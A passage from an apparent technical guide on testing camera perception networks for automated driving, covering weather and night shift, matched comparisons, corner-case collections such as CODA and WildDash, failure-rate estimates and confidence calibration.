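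The counterparts also make the labels more reliable. When part of a night image was too dark to interpret, the annotators could check the same place by day and see, for example, that it was road. They recorded such areas as uncertain, which lets a tester score them separately. Labeling this way took 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours for all the bad-condition images.

GPS matching works well for stop signs because the same sign appears in both images. Pedestrians will have moved, so a test of pedestrian detection still needs to stratify by size. ACDC's camera mounting also differs for fog, rain and snow, so part of any difference in results could come from the mounting.

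Drivers may also behave differently in bad weather. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the share of objects missed in eleven kinds of weather, and attributes one of its results to slower driving in bad weather, which gave the system more frames of each object. If a sign is readable over 60 metres, a camera taking ten frames per second captures it about 43 times at 50 km/h and 72 times at 30 km/h. Testers should compare drives at the same speed to measure how rain affects the image, but keep the slower speed to measure how the whole system performs in rain, because slower driving is one of rain's effects.

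Comparing scores from two data sets would exaggerate the effect of the weather. HRNet, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, scores 80.4 on Cityscapes and 35.3 on ACDC, but the camera and the country also differ between the two. Results on ACDC's night images from DeepLabv3+, another segmentation network, suggest that these other differences affect scores.

| Training images | Score on ACDC night images |
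|---|---|
| Cityscapes, normal conditions | 25.0 |
| ACDC, snow | 38.0 |
| ACDC, fog | 40.7 |
| ACDC, rain | 46.0 |
| ACDC, night | 59.2 |

The networks trained on snow, fog and rain were not trained on ACDC's night images, yet they scored 13 to 21 points higher on them than the Cityscapes network. Part of this gain probably comes from training on images from the same camera and streets. Training on bad weather may also have helped with poor contrast, and the figures can't separate the two effects.

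The number of drives grows quickly as a team adds conditions. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses recordings of 25 combinations of route, weather and lighting, and evaluates three models on the hand-labelled subset.

### Matching existing images

Matching avoids the repeat drives but requires a description of every object. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, tested it on 24,424 simulated pedestrians, which the simulator described automatically. The pedestrians were copies of a limited number of digital figures. A segmentation network scored much worse on figures 9 and 23 than on the best four, and the study tested whether the appearance of those two figures was the cause.

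For each pedestrian in the smaller of two groups, the method finds the most similar pedestrian in the other group. Similarity depends on distance from the vehicle, the share of the body that is visible, the number of pixels, the size of the bounding box and its horizontal position. The method drops pairs that are too dissimilar and averages the remaining differences:

Matched gap = mean of [ IoU(pedestrian) − IoU(its closest match) ]

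The table compares this with the raw gap, the difference between the two groups' average IoU.

| Better figure | Raw gap to figure 9 | Matched gap to figure 9 | Raw gap to figure 23 | Matched gap to figure 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 26 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Figure 9's disadvantage almost vanishes, so it probably did worse because it appeared in harder situations, not because of how it looks. Copies of figure 4 in situations like figure 9's averaged an IoU of only 0.41, compared with 0.60 for figure 4's other copies. Figure 23's disadvantage remains, and more training images of that figure might help, but spending money on more images of figure 9 would be a waste.

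The analysis left out pedestrians that the network missed completely, so it measured only how accurately the network outlined those it found. It also used the training images, which are enough to demonstrate the method but not to predict performance in new scenes. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that an unrecorded attribute could still cause a gap. Contrast with the background, for example, was not among the five attributes.

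There may also be too few suitable matches among real images. ACDC reports that an inspection of the 10,000 BDD100K images with segmentation labels found only 1,346 that showed fog, night, rain or snow.

### Changing one setting in a simulator

A simulator can render the same scene again with a single change. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes a test in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, that moves a pedestrian to a different position in each image. As expected, a segmentation network did better when the pedestrian was closer. But its scores were not symmetric between left and right, so distance was not the only influence. Moving a pedestrian can also change the background behind them and how much of them is hidden, so one changed setting can alter several things in the image.

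Another approach is to vary the scenes at random and use enough of them for the differences to average out. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) used CARLA to generate 4,250 drives of 50 seconds each. The weather and time of day are fixed within each drive, but the starting situation is random. All combinations of conditions are equally common, so night drives are no more likely than day drives to be rainy or crowded. The networks in the table below were trained only on clear daytime scenes.

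| Test condition | Segmentation (mean IoU) | Detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 83.6 | 46.9 |
| Overcast | 79.4 | 41.1 |
| Fog | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 41.3 |
| Dawn or dusk | 60.8 | 37.3 |
| Night | 42.8 | 15.4 |

As with artificial disturbances, the drop in score depends on the task. Rain lowered the segmentation network's score by 35% but the detector's by only 12%, while fog lowered the segmentation network's by 25% and the detector's by 55%.

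SHIFT also contains 600 drives in which the condition changes gradually, for example from day to night and back. Testing on these drives shows how performance falls as the light fades, which a comparison of noon with midnight would miss. When daylight returns, the score of a network with fixed parameters should recover. If the average score over many drives doesn't recover, something other than the light has changed.

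Some networks keep adjusting their parameters while the vehicle is driving. Sun and colleagues found that such adaptation improved segmentation in the new condition but worsened it in the original one, and the loss remained after the original condition returned. Testers of such a network therefore have to measure its clear-weather performance again after a drive through fog or darkness.

### New cameras and other countries

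The choice among the three designs also depends on the safety concern. Domain mismatch, as Abrecht and colleagues define it, covers both a new camera and a new country, but these changes need different tests.

To test a new camera, a team can mount it beside the old one and record with both at once. Traffic, weather and pedestrians are then the same in both images, which differ only because of the cameras and their slightly different positions. This is the closest that real recording comes to rendering a scene twice, and labels made for one image need little adjustment for the other.

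A team cannot change the country as a single condition. Signs, road markings and vehicles will still differ together even if the team matches road type, weather and traffic density. The comparison can support a claim that recall on pedestrians is 4 points lower in Spain than in Germany, since all these differences are part of driving in Spain, but it would not show that Spanish road markings cause the loss.

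### Old recordings against new ones

To test for shift over time, a team can drive an old route again. It might have recorded 40 kilometres of city streets in May 2022 and trained its network on images from that year. In May 2026 it repeats the drive at the same time of day with a new camera of the same model. If recall, stratified by object size, falls from 0.90 to 0.86, changes in the streets and road users are a likely cause. Using the original camera would mix the effects of its four years of ageing with those of the changes in the street. The team can measure the effects of ageing separately by mounting the old camera beside the new one.

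No test set can contain images of 2028. The team could extend the trend and expect to lose another 2 points by then, but this assumes that streets keep changing at the same pace and in the same ways. Images recorded just before electric scooters appeared could not have shown that they were coming. A simulator does not solve this problem, because someone has to imagine a new vehicle before the simulator can render it. The team can still use the measured decline to decide how soon to record again.

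Some changes can be sampled early because the future condition already exists somewhere. A camera that has spent eight years on another vehicle shows roughly what a new one may look like after eight years, and a driving system that will reach a new city next year can be tested there now.

### Varying one attribute of a pedestrian

Tests for data bias compare groups of people. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) did this with eight pedestrian detectors on real images. It added 16,070 labels for gender, 20,115 for age and 3,513 for skin tone. The comparison is realistic but can be confounded. For example, children are shorter than adults, so a higher miss rate for children could be due to their smaller size in the image.

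Matching on height in pixels would show whether something else about children also makes them hard to detect, which would help developers decide what to change. But the raw difference matters too, because it shows which group is worse off. A child whom the detector misses for being short is in just as much danger as one it misses for any other reason.

Synthetic scenes can separate such attributes by design. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026), which concerns networks that recognise what people in a video are doing, presents a set of synthetic videos with seven skin colours, 20 actions, ten versions of each action, two camera positions and three backgrounds. Every combination appears once, which gives 7 × 20 × 10 × 2 × 3 = 8,400 videos, or 1,200 for each skin colour. So any difference in average accuracy between skin colours can't come from one group appearing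 in darker places or performing actions that are harder to recognise.

The study then tests for bias using only the camera position and background that gave the best model performance. This makes the comparison cleaner but could miss a bias that appears only in poor views. For driving, a test of the effect of skin colour or clothing should include dusk and distant pedestrians, where low contrast is most likely to matter.

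Image generators offer a cheaper way to produce similar comparisons. *Are Pose Estimators Ready for the Open World?* (2024) describes a toolkit that creates pairs of images of people who differ in one attribute, such as age, clothing or location. Both images start from shared random noise, which keeps the rest of the picture similar. Automatic checks discard a pair if the attribute is missing or if another pose estimator finds the body in the wrong position. The second check could hide a bias, because if the checking network also performs poorly on a certain kind of clothing, it may remove the pairs that would have exposed the problem.

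### From the simulator to the road

Sun and colleagues compared their simulated results with results on BDD100K, using networks trained on each data set. The ranking of the methods and the general trends agreed, so they conclude that findings from SHIFT also apply to real data. However, individual effects did not always match. With the basic confidence measure, for instance, the calibration error of a segmentation network rose from 3.3% in clear weather to 64.3% in rain in the simulated data, but fell from 9.6% to 7.7% in the real data.

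Even the order of the conditions can differ, as results from the studies above show.

| Task and images | Network | Fog | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, simulated (Sun and colleagues) | DRN-D | 62.4 | 54.6 | 42.8 |
| Segmentation, real (*ACDC*) | DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Detection, simulated (Sun and colleagues) | Faster R-CNN | 21.0 | 41.3 | 15.4 |
| Detection, real (Mahin and colleagues) | Faster R-CNN | 60.0 | 45.2 | 27.8 |

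Night is the hardest condition in every row, but the order of fog and rain reverses between simulation and reality for both tasks. The rows also differ in networks, training data, weather intensity and, for detection, the exact score, so the reversal doesn't prove that the simulated weather is wrong. Still, a team can't use simulated scores alone to prioritize real fog and rain.

A simulator's settings may not correspond to physical quantities, which makes the effect of a changed condition harder to measure. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers should compare simulated rain with real rain by intensity, drop size, drop speed, and distribution through the scene. They should then check that perception gets worse in the same pattern under both. Simulated rain could look convincing to a person and still fail both checks.

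Tests with a real vehicle are usually too few to repeat the whole simulated programme. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) ran 9,726 simulated scenarios in its first set of experiments and only a limited number with a physical vehicle. Perception also degraded in the real tests, as expected from the simulation. This supports the direction of the effects, but it is a weak test because almost anyone would expect perception to get worse in difficult conditions.

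A stronger check is to predict the size of a loss in simulation and then measure it on the road. Suppose the simulator predicts that recall on stop signs will fall by 5 points at dusk and 15 at night, and paired recordings of real signs show losses of 6 and 14. The team has some reason to trust the simulated values for light levels in between. If the real losses are 2 and 30, the simulator is still useful for finding scenes to investigate, but the team should not use its figures to support claims about performance on the road.

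Such a comparison should use the drop in score from day to night, measured separately on real and simulated images. A network trained on real images may do worse on simulated ones at any time of day because they look artificial. If this handicap is the same by day and night, subtracting the night score from the day score removes it. The subtraction does not correct for headlights or shadows that the simulator renders badly, since these affect only the night images.

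### How far a measured effect reaches

As with a perturbation set, a claim about the effect covers only the named factor and the range tested. For example, ACDC's rain images show only intense rain, so they can't be used to measure the effect of drizzle. A team that has tested night and rain separately still has to test rainy nights.

Unrecorded factors remain a risk with real images, but a tester can estimate how strong they would have to be. When a factor has the same effect in both conditions, as size did in the first example, the false drop is:

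False drop = effect of the factor on recall × difference in how common it is

For size, this is 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.09. Suppose a drop of 9 points remains after the team matches for size, and someone suggests it is because people wear darker clothes at night. If dark clothes lower recall by 15 points, they would have to be 60 percentage points more common in the night images to explain the whole drop. The team can check this in an afternoon by labeling the clothes of 100 pedestrians from each set.

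## Collecting rare and difficult cases

A controlled-shift set needs a condition, such as darkness, that is common enough to fill hundreds of images. Crossing guards with stop signs, overturned lorries and animals on the road are too rare for that, and too varied to cover in one comparison. Testers put images of them in a corner-case set, mainly to find failures. What a result means depends largely on how the testers chose the images, and the term "corner case" is little help in choosing them because it has several meanings.

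### Four meanings of "corner case"

A case can be rare in the world, absent from the training data, hard for any observer, or hard for one particular network. A case often has some of these properties without the others, as the examples below show for an imaginary network trained on daytime city images.

| Situation | Rare on the road | Absent from training | Hard for people | Hard for this network |
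|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear in a residential street | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown until tested |
| Pedestrian in front of a low sun | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Ordinary street at night | No | Yes | Slightly | Probably |
| Parked van that it misses for no visible reason | No | No | No | Yes |

Published definitions differ in the same way. An early one, from *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019), requires an unpredictable, relevant object in a relevant location. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) use only the distribution P of the training examples. They call an image x with label y a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, so bears would stop being corner cases if they were added to the training data. They criticise hand-written lists of examples, one of which counts a traffic jam as an anomaly although some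 automated driving systems already on sale work only in traffic jams. Their own definition is harder to apply because a team cannot calculate P directly for camera images and has to approximate it.

Some collections also require that a case be dangerous. *nuReasoning* (2026), a set of unusual driving clips, excludes a rare object unless it makes the vehicle respond, for example by braking. A team should state what it counts as a rare or difficult case, because the remedy for a failure depends on the kind of case. More training images may help a network recognize bears, but if the sun has completely washed out a pedestrian in the image, the vehicle needs another sensor.

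### Sensor, content and temporal levels

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen et al., 2021) describes five levels of corner case, with concrete example scenes. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein et al., 2021) uses three broader layers.

| Layer | Level | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Pixel | A fallen leaf sticks to the windscreen |
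| Content | Domain | A car from continental Europe drives in Britain, where traffic keeps left |
| Content | Object | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Content | Scene | A tree lies across the road after a storm |
| Temporal | Scenario | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

Perturbation sets and controlled-shift sets already cover much of the first two rows, so a corner-case set adds the most at the object, scene and scenario levels.

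Temporal cases need image sequences. Bogdoll and colleagues show a pedestrian who is crossing a junction, disappears behind a turning car and then reappears. In a test on still images, an empty road would be the correct answer for the frame where the pedestrian is hidden, although any driver would know that the pedestrian is there. Some temporal cases hardly test perception. Overtaking a cyclist, for example, is risky even if the network detects the cyclist perfectly.

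Bogdoll and colleagues also mention a "method layer" for cases where a network reaches its own limits, for instance because of gaps in its training data. The van in the first table would belong there, and nobody could pick it out by looking at the image.

### Working through a hazard checklist

Engineers in the chemical industry use hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) to work out how a plant might fail. They divide the plant into parts, list the parameters of each part, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" or "other than". *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) describes CV-HAZOP, which applies this method to cameras and image processing.

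The team followed light from its source through the air and off objects to the lens, the sensor and the algorithm. They divided this process into seven parts with 52 parameters, and paired each parameter with each of 17 guide words to get 884 combinations. "No" with "texture", for example, could mean a surface so uniform that an algorithm finds nothing to match, while "close" with "reflectance" could mean a mirror image so large that the algorithm treats it as a real scene. Over a year, experts wrote down what each combination could mean and identified 947 hazards. The published list later grew to 1,470 entries.

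A team has to narrow this general list to its own task. Six experts did so for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras. They set aside 552 of the 947 entries as irrelevant and another 106 because they could not judge them from images alone. The 194 KITTI image pairs they examined contained examples of only 76 of the remaining 289 entries. The other 213 can serve as a list of new test images to collect.

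Zendel and the team also checked whether the hazards were really difficult. Six stereo algorithms made more errors in the image areas that the experts had marked than in control patches. The KITTI results were erratic, partly because the laser scanner that supplied the reference distances is also unreliable on dark or reflective surfaces. None of the six algorithms used neural networks, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about what is difficult for a DNN.

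### Searching recordings and field events

A team with a checklist still has to find or stage the images, though recorded driving may already contain them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *CODA*, a set of unusual road objects, by searching about a million Chinese street scenes in three automatic steps. They used laser measurements to find objects standing above the ground, a segmentation network to remove buildings and vegetation, and a detector to remove objects it already recognised. People then inspected the remaining scenes, about 10% of the original set, and kept 1,057, or roughly 0.1% of the original set.

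Later searches work on a larger scale. *WOD-E2E* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, reports that an automatic search selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the recordings. Human reviewers kept 30% of that selection, or 0.03% of the recordings. *nuReasoning* uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model, to score each clip from 1 to 10 on its value as an unusual case.

A condition that is rare in recordings may be common on the road. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents 1,000 nine-second scenarios and counts night driving among the unusual ones because 88% of the scenarios took place by day. This is a reasonable way to balance a data set, but it does not indicate how often a vehicle will drive at night.

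Vehicles in service can also collect cases. Bogdoll and colleagues propose using descriptions of corner cases to trigger recording across a fleet. A simpler trigger might be hard braking or a safety driver taking the wheel, which can catch situations that nobody had described in advance. But such a trigger misses failures without visible consequences, such as when the network overlooks a pedestrian who stays on the pavement. Accidents are too rare to fill a test set, which is one reason for special collections such as *PREPER* (Bakker, 2024), a public data set of situations just before a crash.

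### Choosing images that one network got wrong

The quickest way to collect difficult images is to take the ones the network got wrong. This works well for finding defects, but it distorts comparisons with other networks.

Suppose detectors A and B each miss 100 of the same 10,000 pedestrians, including 20 that both miss. If a team tests both detectors on the 100 pedestrians that A missed, A finds none and B finds 80, although the two are equally good. Pooling the misses of both detectors gives 180 pedestrians, of whom each detector finds 80. That makes the comparison between A and B fair, but a third detector of the same quality might miss only 40 of the 180 and appear far better than either.

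Retraining can look like an improvement for the same reason. If the team trains A again from a different random starting point, the new copy might still miss 100 pedestrians, but only 60 of them would be ones the first copy missed. On the set of old failures, the new copy would then find 40 pedestrians that the first copy missed, even though it is no better overall.

CODA has a mild form of this bias. Li and colleagues used a Cascade R-CNN detector to remove recognised objects, then tested other Cascade R-CNN detectors, which they had trained on different data, on what remained. Because the training data differed, the filter did not guarantee failure, but it probably put similar detectors at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues defend the filter because it works without labels and keeps difficult examples of familiar classes. For a fair comparison, a team should choose images without using any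 of the networks it wants to compare, for example by using a checklist.

### WildDash and tests with no right label

Zendel and colleagues used CV-HAZOP to plan WildDash, a set of driving scenes from around the world with a public benchmark for segmentation networks. They recorded which hazards each image contains, so the benchmark can report how much a network's score drops for each hazard. Each drop is a difference between scores on different images, so it can have the same confounders as any unmatched comparison of conditions.

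WildDash also introduced negative tests to road-scene segmentation. In ordinary software testing, a negative test gives a program an input outside its specification and checks that it returns an error message. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) gives a picture of a beach as one example from WildDash. A driving network should not label it as a street.

On ordinary test images, a network can score higher by guessing when it cannot interpret a region. If it guesses on 100 such regions and is right about 20, it gains 20 correct answers that it would have missed by declining to answer, even though the other 80 guesses might mislead the vehicle's planning software. In a negative test, every such guess counts as an error.

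A network that always declines passes every negative test, so the result should be reported with a score on ordinary images. MiniCPM-V-4.5, which answered "stop" to every blank image but "slow" to almost every road scene, might do well on negative tests and still be useless for driving. An empty list of objects is the right output from a detector when the road is empty, but it could also mean that the camera is covered. To test whether a detector declines, a team therefore has to give it a separate way to report that it cannot judge the image.

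WildDash 2, published in 2022, has more than 20 times as many test images as the first version. Zendel and colleagues also trained prototype classifiers to find hazards in raw video, which reduces manual searching.

### Sets of unfamiliar objects

Many corner-case sets focus on objects that the training labels don't include, but deciding which objects belong in them can be difficult. For example, Lost and Found, an early set of objects on German roads, treats children and bicycles as unfamiliar, although both appear in the Cityscapes training images.

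Chan and colleagues tied the definition to the 19 Cityscapes classes. Their first test set has 100 images from the web with objects that fit none of these classes, such as animals and unknown vehicles. A car in a new colour does not count. The second has 327 images of obstacles on the road ahead, such as tree stumps and stuffed toys, which a network should detect whether or not they belong to a class it was trained on.

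CODA followed in 2022 with 1,500 scenes and 5,937 objects. The best standard detector reached an average recall of only 12.8%. More than 90% of the objects fall outside the usual classes, and a detector restricted to those classes cannot label a dog correctly even in a clear image. Li and colleagues therefore separate new classes from unusual examples of familiar classes, such as an odd-looking cyclist.

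Results on the 2021 sets are now close to the maximum. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) compares the average precision of several methods that mark unfamiliar pixels. The table shows results for methods trained on Cityscapes and tested on the 100 web images and on ISSU, a larger driving set from 2025.

| Method | Web images (2021) | ISSU, static | ISSU, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 96.3 | 55.5 | 37.2 |
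| SAFe | 95.9 | 32.1 | 28.7 |
| RbA | 94.5 | 56.4 | 24.6 |
| EAM | 93.8 | 54.5 | 35.6 |

A score of 96 on the older set evidently doesn't mean a method can find unfamiliar objects in general. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because average precision tends to fall when the target pixels make up less of the image. They make up almost 14% of all pixels in the web images, far more than a stray object normally would. SAFe does much better on ISSU's road obstacles, scoring 93.8 on the static images and 85.8 on the temporal ones.

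A method can also score well on pixels while doing poorly on whole objects. *OoDIS* (2024) relabelled the older images so that testers could check whether a method outlines each unfamiliar object separately. On the web images, SAFe's average precision is 95.9 for pixels but 17.7 for separate objects.

Newer methods also make it less clear which objects count as "unfamiliar". SAFe relies on DINOv3, a network that learned from a huge collection of unlabelled images. Those images almost certainly included many of the animals in these sets, so these animals are not new to the system even though they are missing from the Cityscapes labels.

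Recent collections move closer to real driving. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 scenes by day and night and in rain and snow, and found that unseen objects are still a major challenge for current 3D perception. Other new sets test the vehicle's decisions. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), for example, gives planning systems pairs of real scenes to show how a hazard changes the plan. A bad plan in such a test may come from a missed object or from a poor decision about an object that the system detected, so testing perception also requires the network's detections.

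### From 40 failures to a failure rate

Suppose a team chooses 100 images of crossing guards holding up stop signs, and the network misses 40 of the signs. That proves that the failure exists, but to estimate a failure rate for the road, the team also needs to know how common such scenes are:

Contribution to the failure rate = frequency of the case × failure rate in such cases

If a crossing guard appears in one of every 10,000 frames, and the 100 images are a random sample of the frames with crossing guards, these cases add 0.0001 × 0.40 = 0.00004 to the overall failure rate, or 4 failures per 100,000 frames. Both the assumed frequency and the assumption of random sampling need checking.

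If the sample is random, the miss rate is probably between 30% and 50%, which gives 3 to 5 failures per 100,000 frames. The way the team chose the images could affect this estimate much more than chance does. Images from the network's past errors would make the miss rate too high, while web photographs that show the guard large and in the centre would probably make it too low. The team can check by having people mark every crossing guard in randomly chosen recordings, without the network's help, and testing the network on those. If it misses 10 of 100 signs, the contribution falls to 1 failure per 100,000 frames.

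The frequency is often even less certain. Suppose the team found 100 frames with crossing guards in a random million. At ten frames per second, a guard in view for five seconds appears in 50 frames, so the 100 frames may come from just two encounters. Two observed encounters are compatible with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 per million frames. At a miss rate of 40%, the contribution could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 per 100,000 frames. The team needs more drives to narrow this range, since more frames of the same two guards would not help.

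The share of unusual scenes in a published data set is a poor substitute for this count. Waymo's share fell by 70% when people reviewed the automatic selection, so it depends heavily on how "unusual" is defined. CODA's 0.1% leaves out objects that the filtering detector recognised and any that the automatic search missed.

Counting encounters would also make the result more useful. Four failures per 100,000 frames is about 1.4 missed frames per hour of driving. If the misses are scattered, later software may compensate for them, but if they are all concentrated on the same guards, the vehicle overlooks two guards in every five.

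A team can add up these contributions for cases that do not overlap, such as crossing guards, bears and fallen trees. The total is only a minimum for all rare cases, because it leaves out any kind that nobody thought to include.

### What people cannot foresee

Willers and colleagues argue that this omission is hard to avoid. A network responds to pixels, not meaning, so people can hardly identify in advance which situations will be rare for it. A bear may be easy for it because the outline resembles that of a large dog, while an ordinary van in an unusual combination of light and background may be unlike anything in the training data.

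The objection counts against relying on a checklist alone. The targeted tests and random field data that Willers and colleagues recommend cover different gaps.

| | People can describe the case | People cannot describe the case |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly common | Checklist or random recording | Random recording |
| Very rare | Checklist | Neither is reliable |

A team would have to record about 3,000 hours of driving to have a 95% chance of encountering a situation that occurs once in 1,000 hours. If the situation is on a checklist, the team could stage it in an afternoon. But if a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 for reasons that no checklist describes, a random sample of 3,000 pedestrians has a 95% chance of including at least one miss. The team will notice the miss only if someone labels the images or another sensor contradicts the network.

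The bottom right cell is the main difficulty. Willers and colleagues concede that driving long enough to cover everything is practically impossible. Schmidt and colleagues offer some help, since a program can search unlabelled recordings for images far from the training data without anyone having to describe them first. Its usefulness depends on how reliably it detects unfamiliar images.

### What a clean pass leaves unknown

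A corner-case set best supports an existence claim, because one confirmed failure is enough to prove it, no matter how the team found the image. Confirming a failure requires some care when the object is unfamiliar, because the correct label may be in dispute. Chan and colleagues, for example, mention the unclear boundary between cars, vans and rickshaws.

A test without failures supports a much weaker conclusion. If the network detects the sign in all of 100 randomly sampled encounters with crossing guards, the team can be 95% confident that its miss rate for such encounters is below 3%. If one frame in 10,000 shows such an encounter and the same limit holds per frame, these misses add fewer than 3 failures per million frames. If the 100 images show only five different guards, the limit rises to about 45%, even if the network handles every image of a given guard alike. If the team chose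 or staged the images, it cannot use them to calculate a limit on the miss rate on the road.

Passing a test set of rare and difficult cases does not show that a network can handle kinds of cases missing from the set. The result also loses its value once developers have trained on the images.

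## Testing whether the network's confidence can be trusted

A wrong output does less harm if its confidence is low. If a network labels a fallen tree as road with a confidence of 0.4, the vehicle can slow down and give more weight to its radar. At a confidence of 0.95, it has no reason to do either. Testers can ask three separate questions about the confidence score:

- **Calibration:** are predictions with a confidence of 0.9 right 90% of the time?
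- **Ranking:** do wrong predictions get lower confidence than right ones?
- **Novelty detection:** does confidence fall when the input is unlike the training images?

A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. If it gives every detection a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. A network that gives 0.6 to every right detection and 0.5 to every wrong one ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated. A network can also be well calibrated and rank its detections well in ordinary street scenes, yet still report a bear as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.95.

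### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | accuracy(b) − confidence(b) |

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose one bin holds 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the only other bin holds 400 with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

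The measured calibration error depends on the number of bins. If a perfectly calibrated network makes 1,000 predictions, all with a confidence very close to 0.9, chance alone moves the accuracy in each bin slightly away from 0.9, and moves it further in bins with fewer predictions.

| Bins | Predictions per bin | ECE to expect from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.024 |
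| 100 | 10 | 0.070 |

Using too few bins can hide calibration errors, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that people usually choose 10, 15 or 20 bins, more or less arbitrarily. Any of these will do for most purposes if the tester uses the same number throughout.

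A small test set inflates the ECE in the same way. With ten bins, the perfectly calibrated network above would score about 0.02 on 950 predictions and 0.12 on 50. Since a fog set is normally much smaller than a clear-weather set, a tester who compares the two should draw the same number of predictions from each. Lane reports that a tester needs at least 500 samples to reliably detect a calibration error of 10%, and 10,000 to detect one of 2%, even with versions of the measure that correct for this bias.

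### A small average gap and a large one in fog

Held-out images are the right test set for measuring calibration in normal driving, but average calibration across them can hide a serious fault in a rare condition. Suppose a network makes 1,000 detections, all with a confidence of 0.9.

| Condition | Detections | Right | Accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 950 | 855 | 0.90 | 0 |
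| Fog | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| All | 1,000 | 885 | 0.885 | 0.015 |

The pooled gap is only 0.015, even though four in ten detections in fog are wrong and the confidence implies one in ten. The pooled gap could even be zero if 870 of the clear-weather detections had been correct, because the network's slight underconfidence in clear weather would have exactly cancelled its overconfidence in fog.

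To reveal the problem, the tester has to calculate the gap for each condition separately. More bins would not help, because every detection has the same confidence. Fifty detections are enough to show that the network is overconfident in fog, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.44. A controlled-shift set with several hundred foggy detections would narrow this range.

### Missed objects and badly placed boxes

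A classifier reports a confidence for every image, but a detector reports none for a pedestrian it misses. The detection version of the ECE therefore compares confidence with precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and leaves out missed objects. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) also leaves them out when it estimates the probability that each box is wrong, and counts them separately.

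A calibration measure covers wrong detections but ignores missed objects, and a detector can miss many objects. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, tested a version of Faster R-CNN on street scenes from a different data set than the one it was trained on. Only 13.2% of its detections were wrong, but it missed 58.1% of the objects.

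A drop in recall can make a detector's calibration look better. If a detector finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear images but only 300 in heavy fog, the 300 it still finds are probably the nearest and easiest, and the confidence of those detections may closely match their precision. Reports of a detector's calibration should therefore always include its recall.

One way to cover missed objects is to assess the whole image instead of each box. *LFA (2026)* trains a separate monitor to flag images in which the detector has missed at least one object. A tester with labelled images can then check whether the flagged images contain more misses than the others.

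The position of the box also makes confidence harder to assess. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) give an example with two detections whose boxes overlap the annotated ones with an IoU of 0.74 and 0.48. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the first counts as correct and the second as wrong, so the ideal confidences are 1 and 0. They propose that the confidence should equal the IoU instead, which would give 0.74 and 0.48 and provide the rest of the vehicle with a measure of how well each box fits.

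A detector can be well calibrated under one definition of calibration and poorly calibrated under another. When Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted a detector's confidence to match its precision, the ordinary calibration error fell from 12.8% to 0.9%, but an error measure that accounts for box overlap rose from 13.2% to 16.3%. A team therefore has to decide what its confidence score should mean before testing it.

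The confidence cut-off also affects the result, because detections below it are excluded from the calculation. In the same study, one calibration method beat simple rescaling at a cut-off of 0.30, the value most papers use, but did worse at every other cut-off tested. It makes sense to test at the cut-off the vehicle will use. Testers should also measure the detector's final output, since *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors (2022)* shows that the processing steps after Faster R-CNN can turn underconfidence into overconfidence.

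Calibration can also vary within the image. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection (2020)* sorts detections by confidence and by the box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height, which can reveal that a detector is overconfident about small objects near the edge. Using five bins for each of the five quantities gives 5⁵ = 3,125 bins, most of which would be nearly empty with a test set of ordinary size. For a safety test, it is more practical to divide detections into two or three groups by object size.

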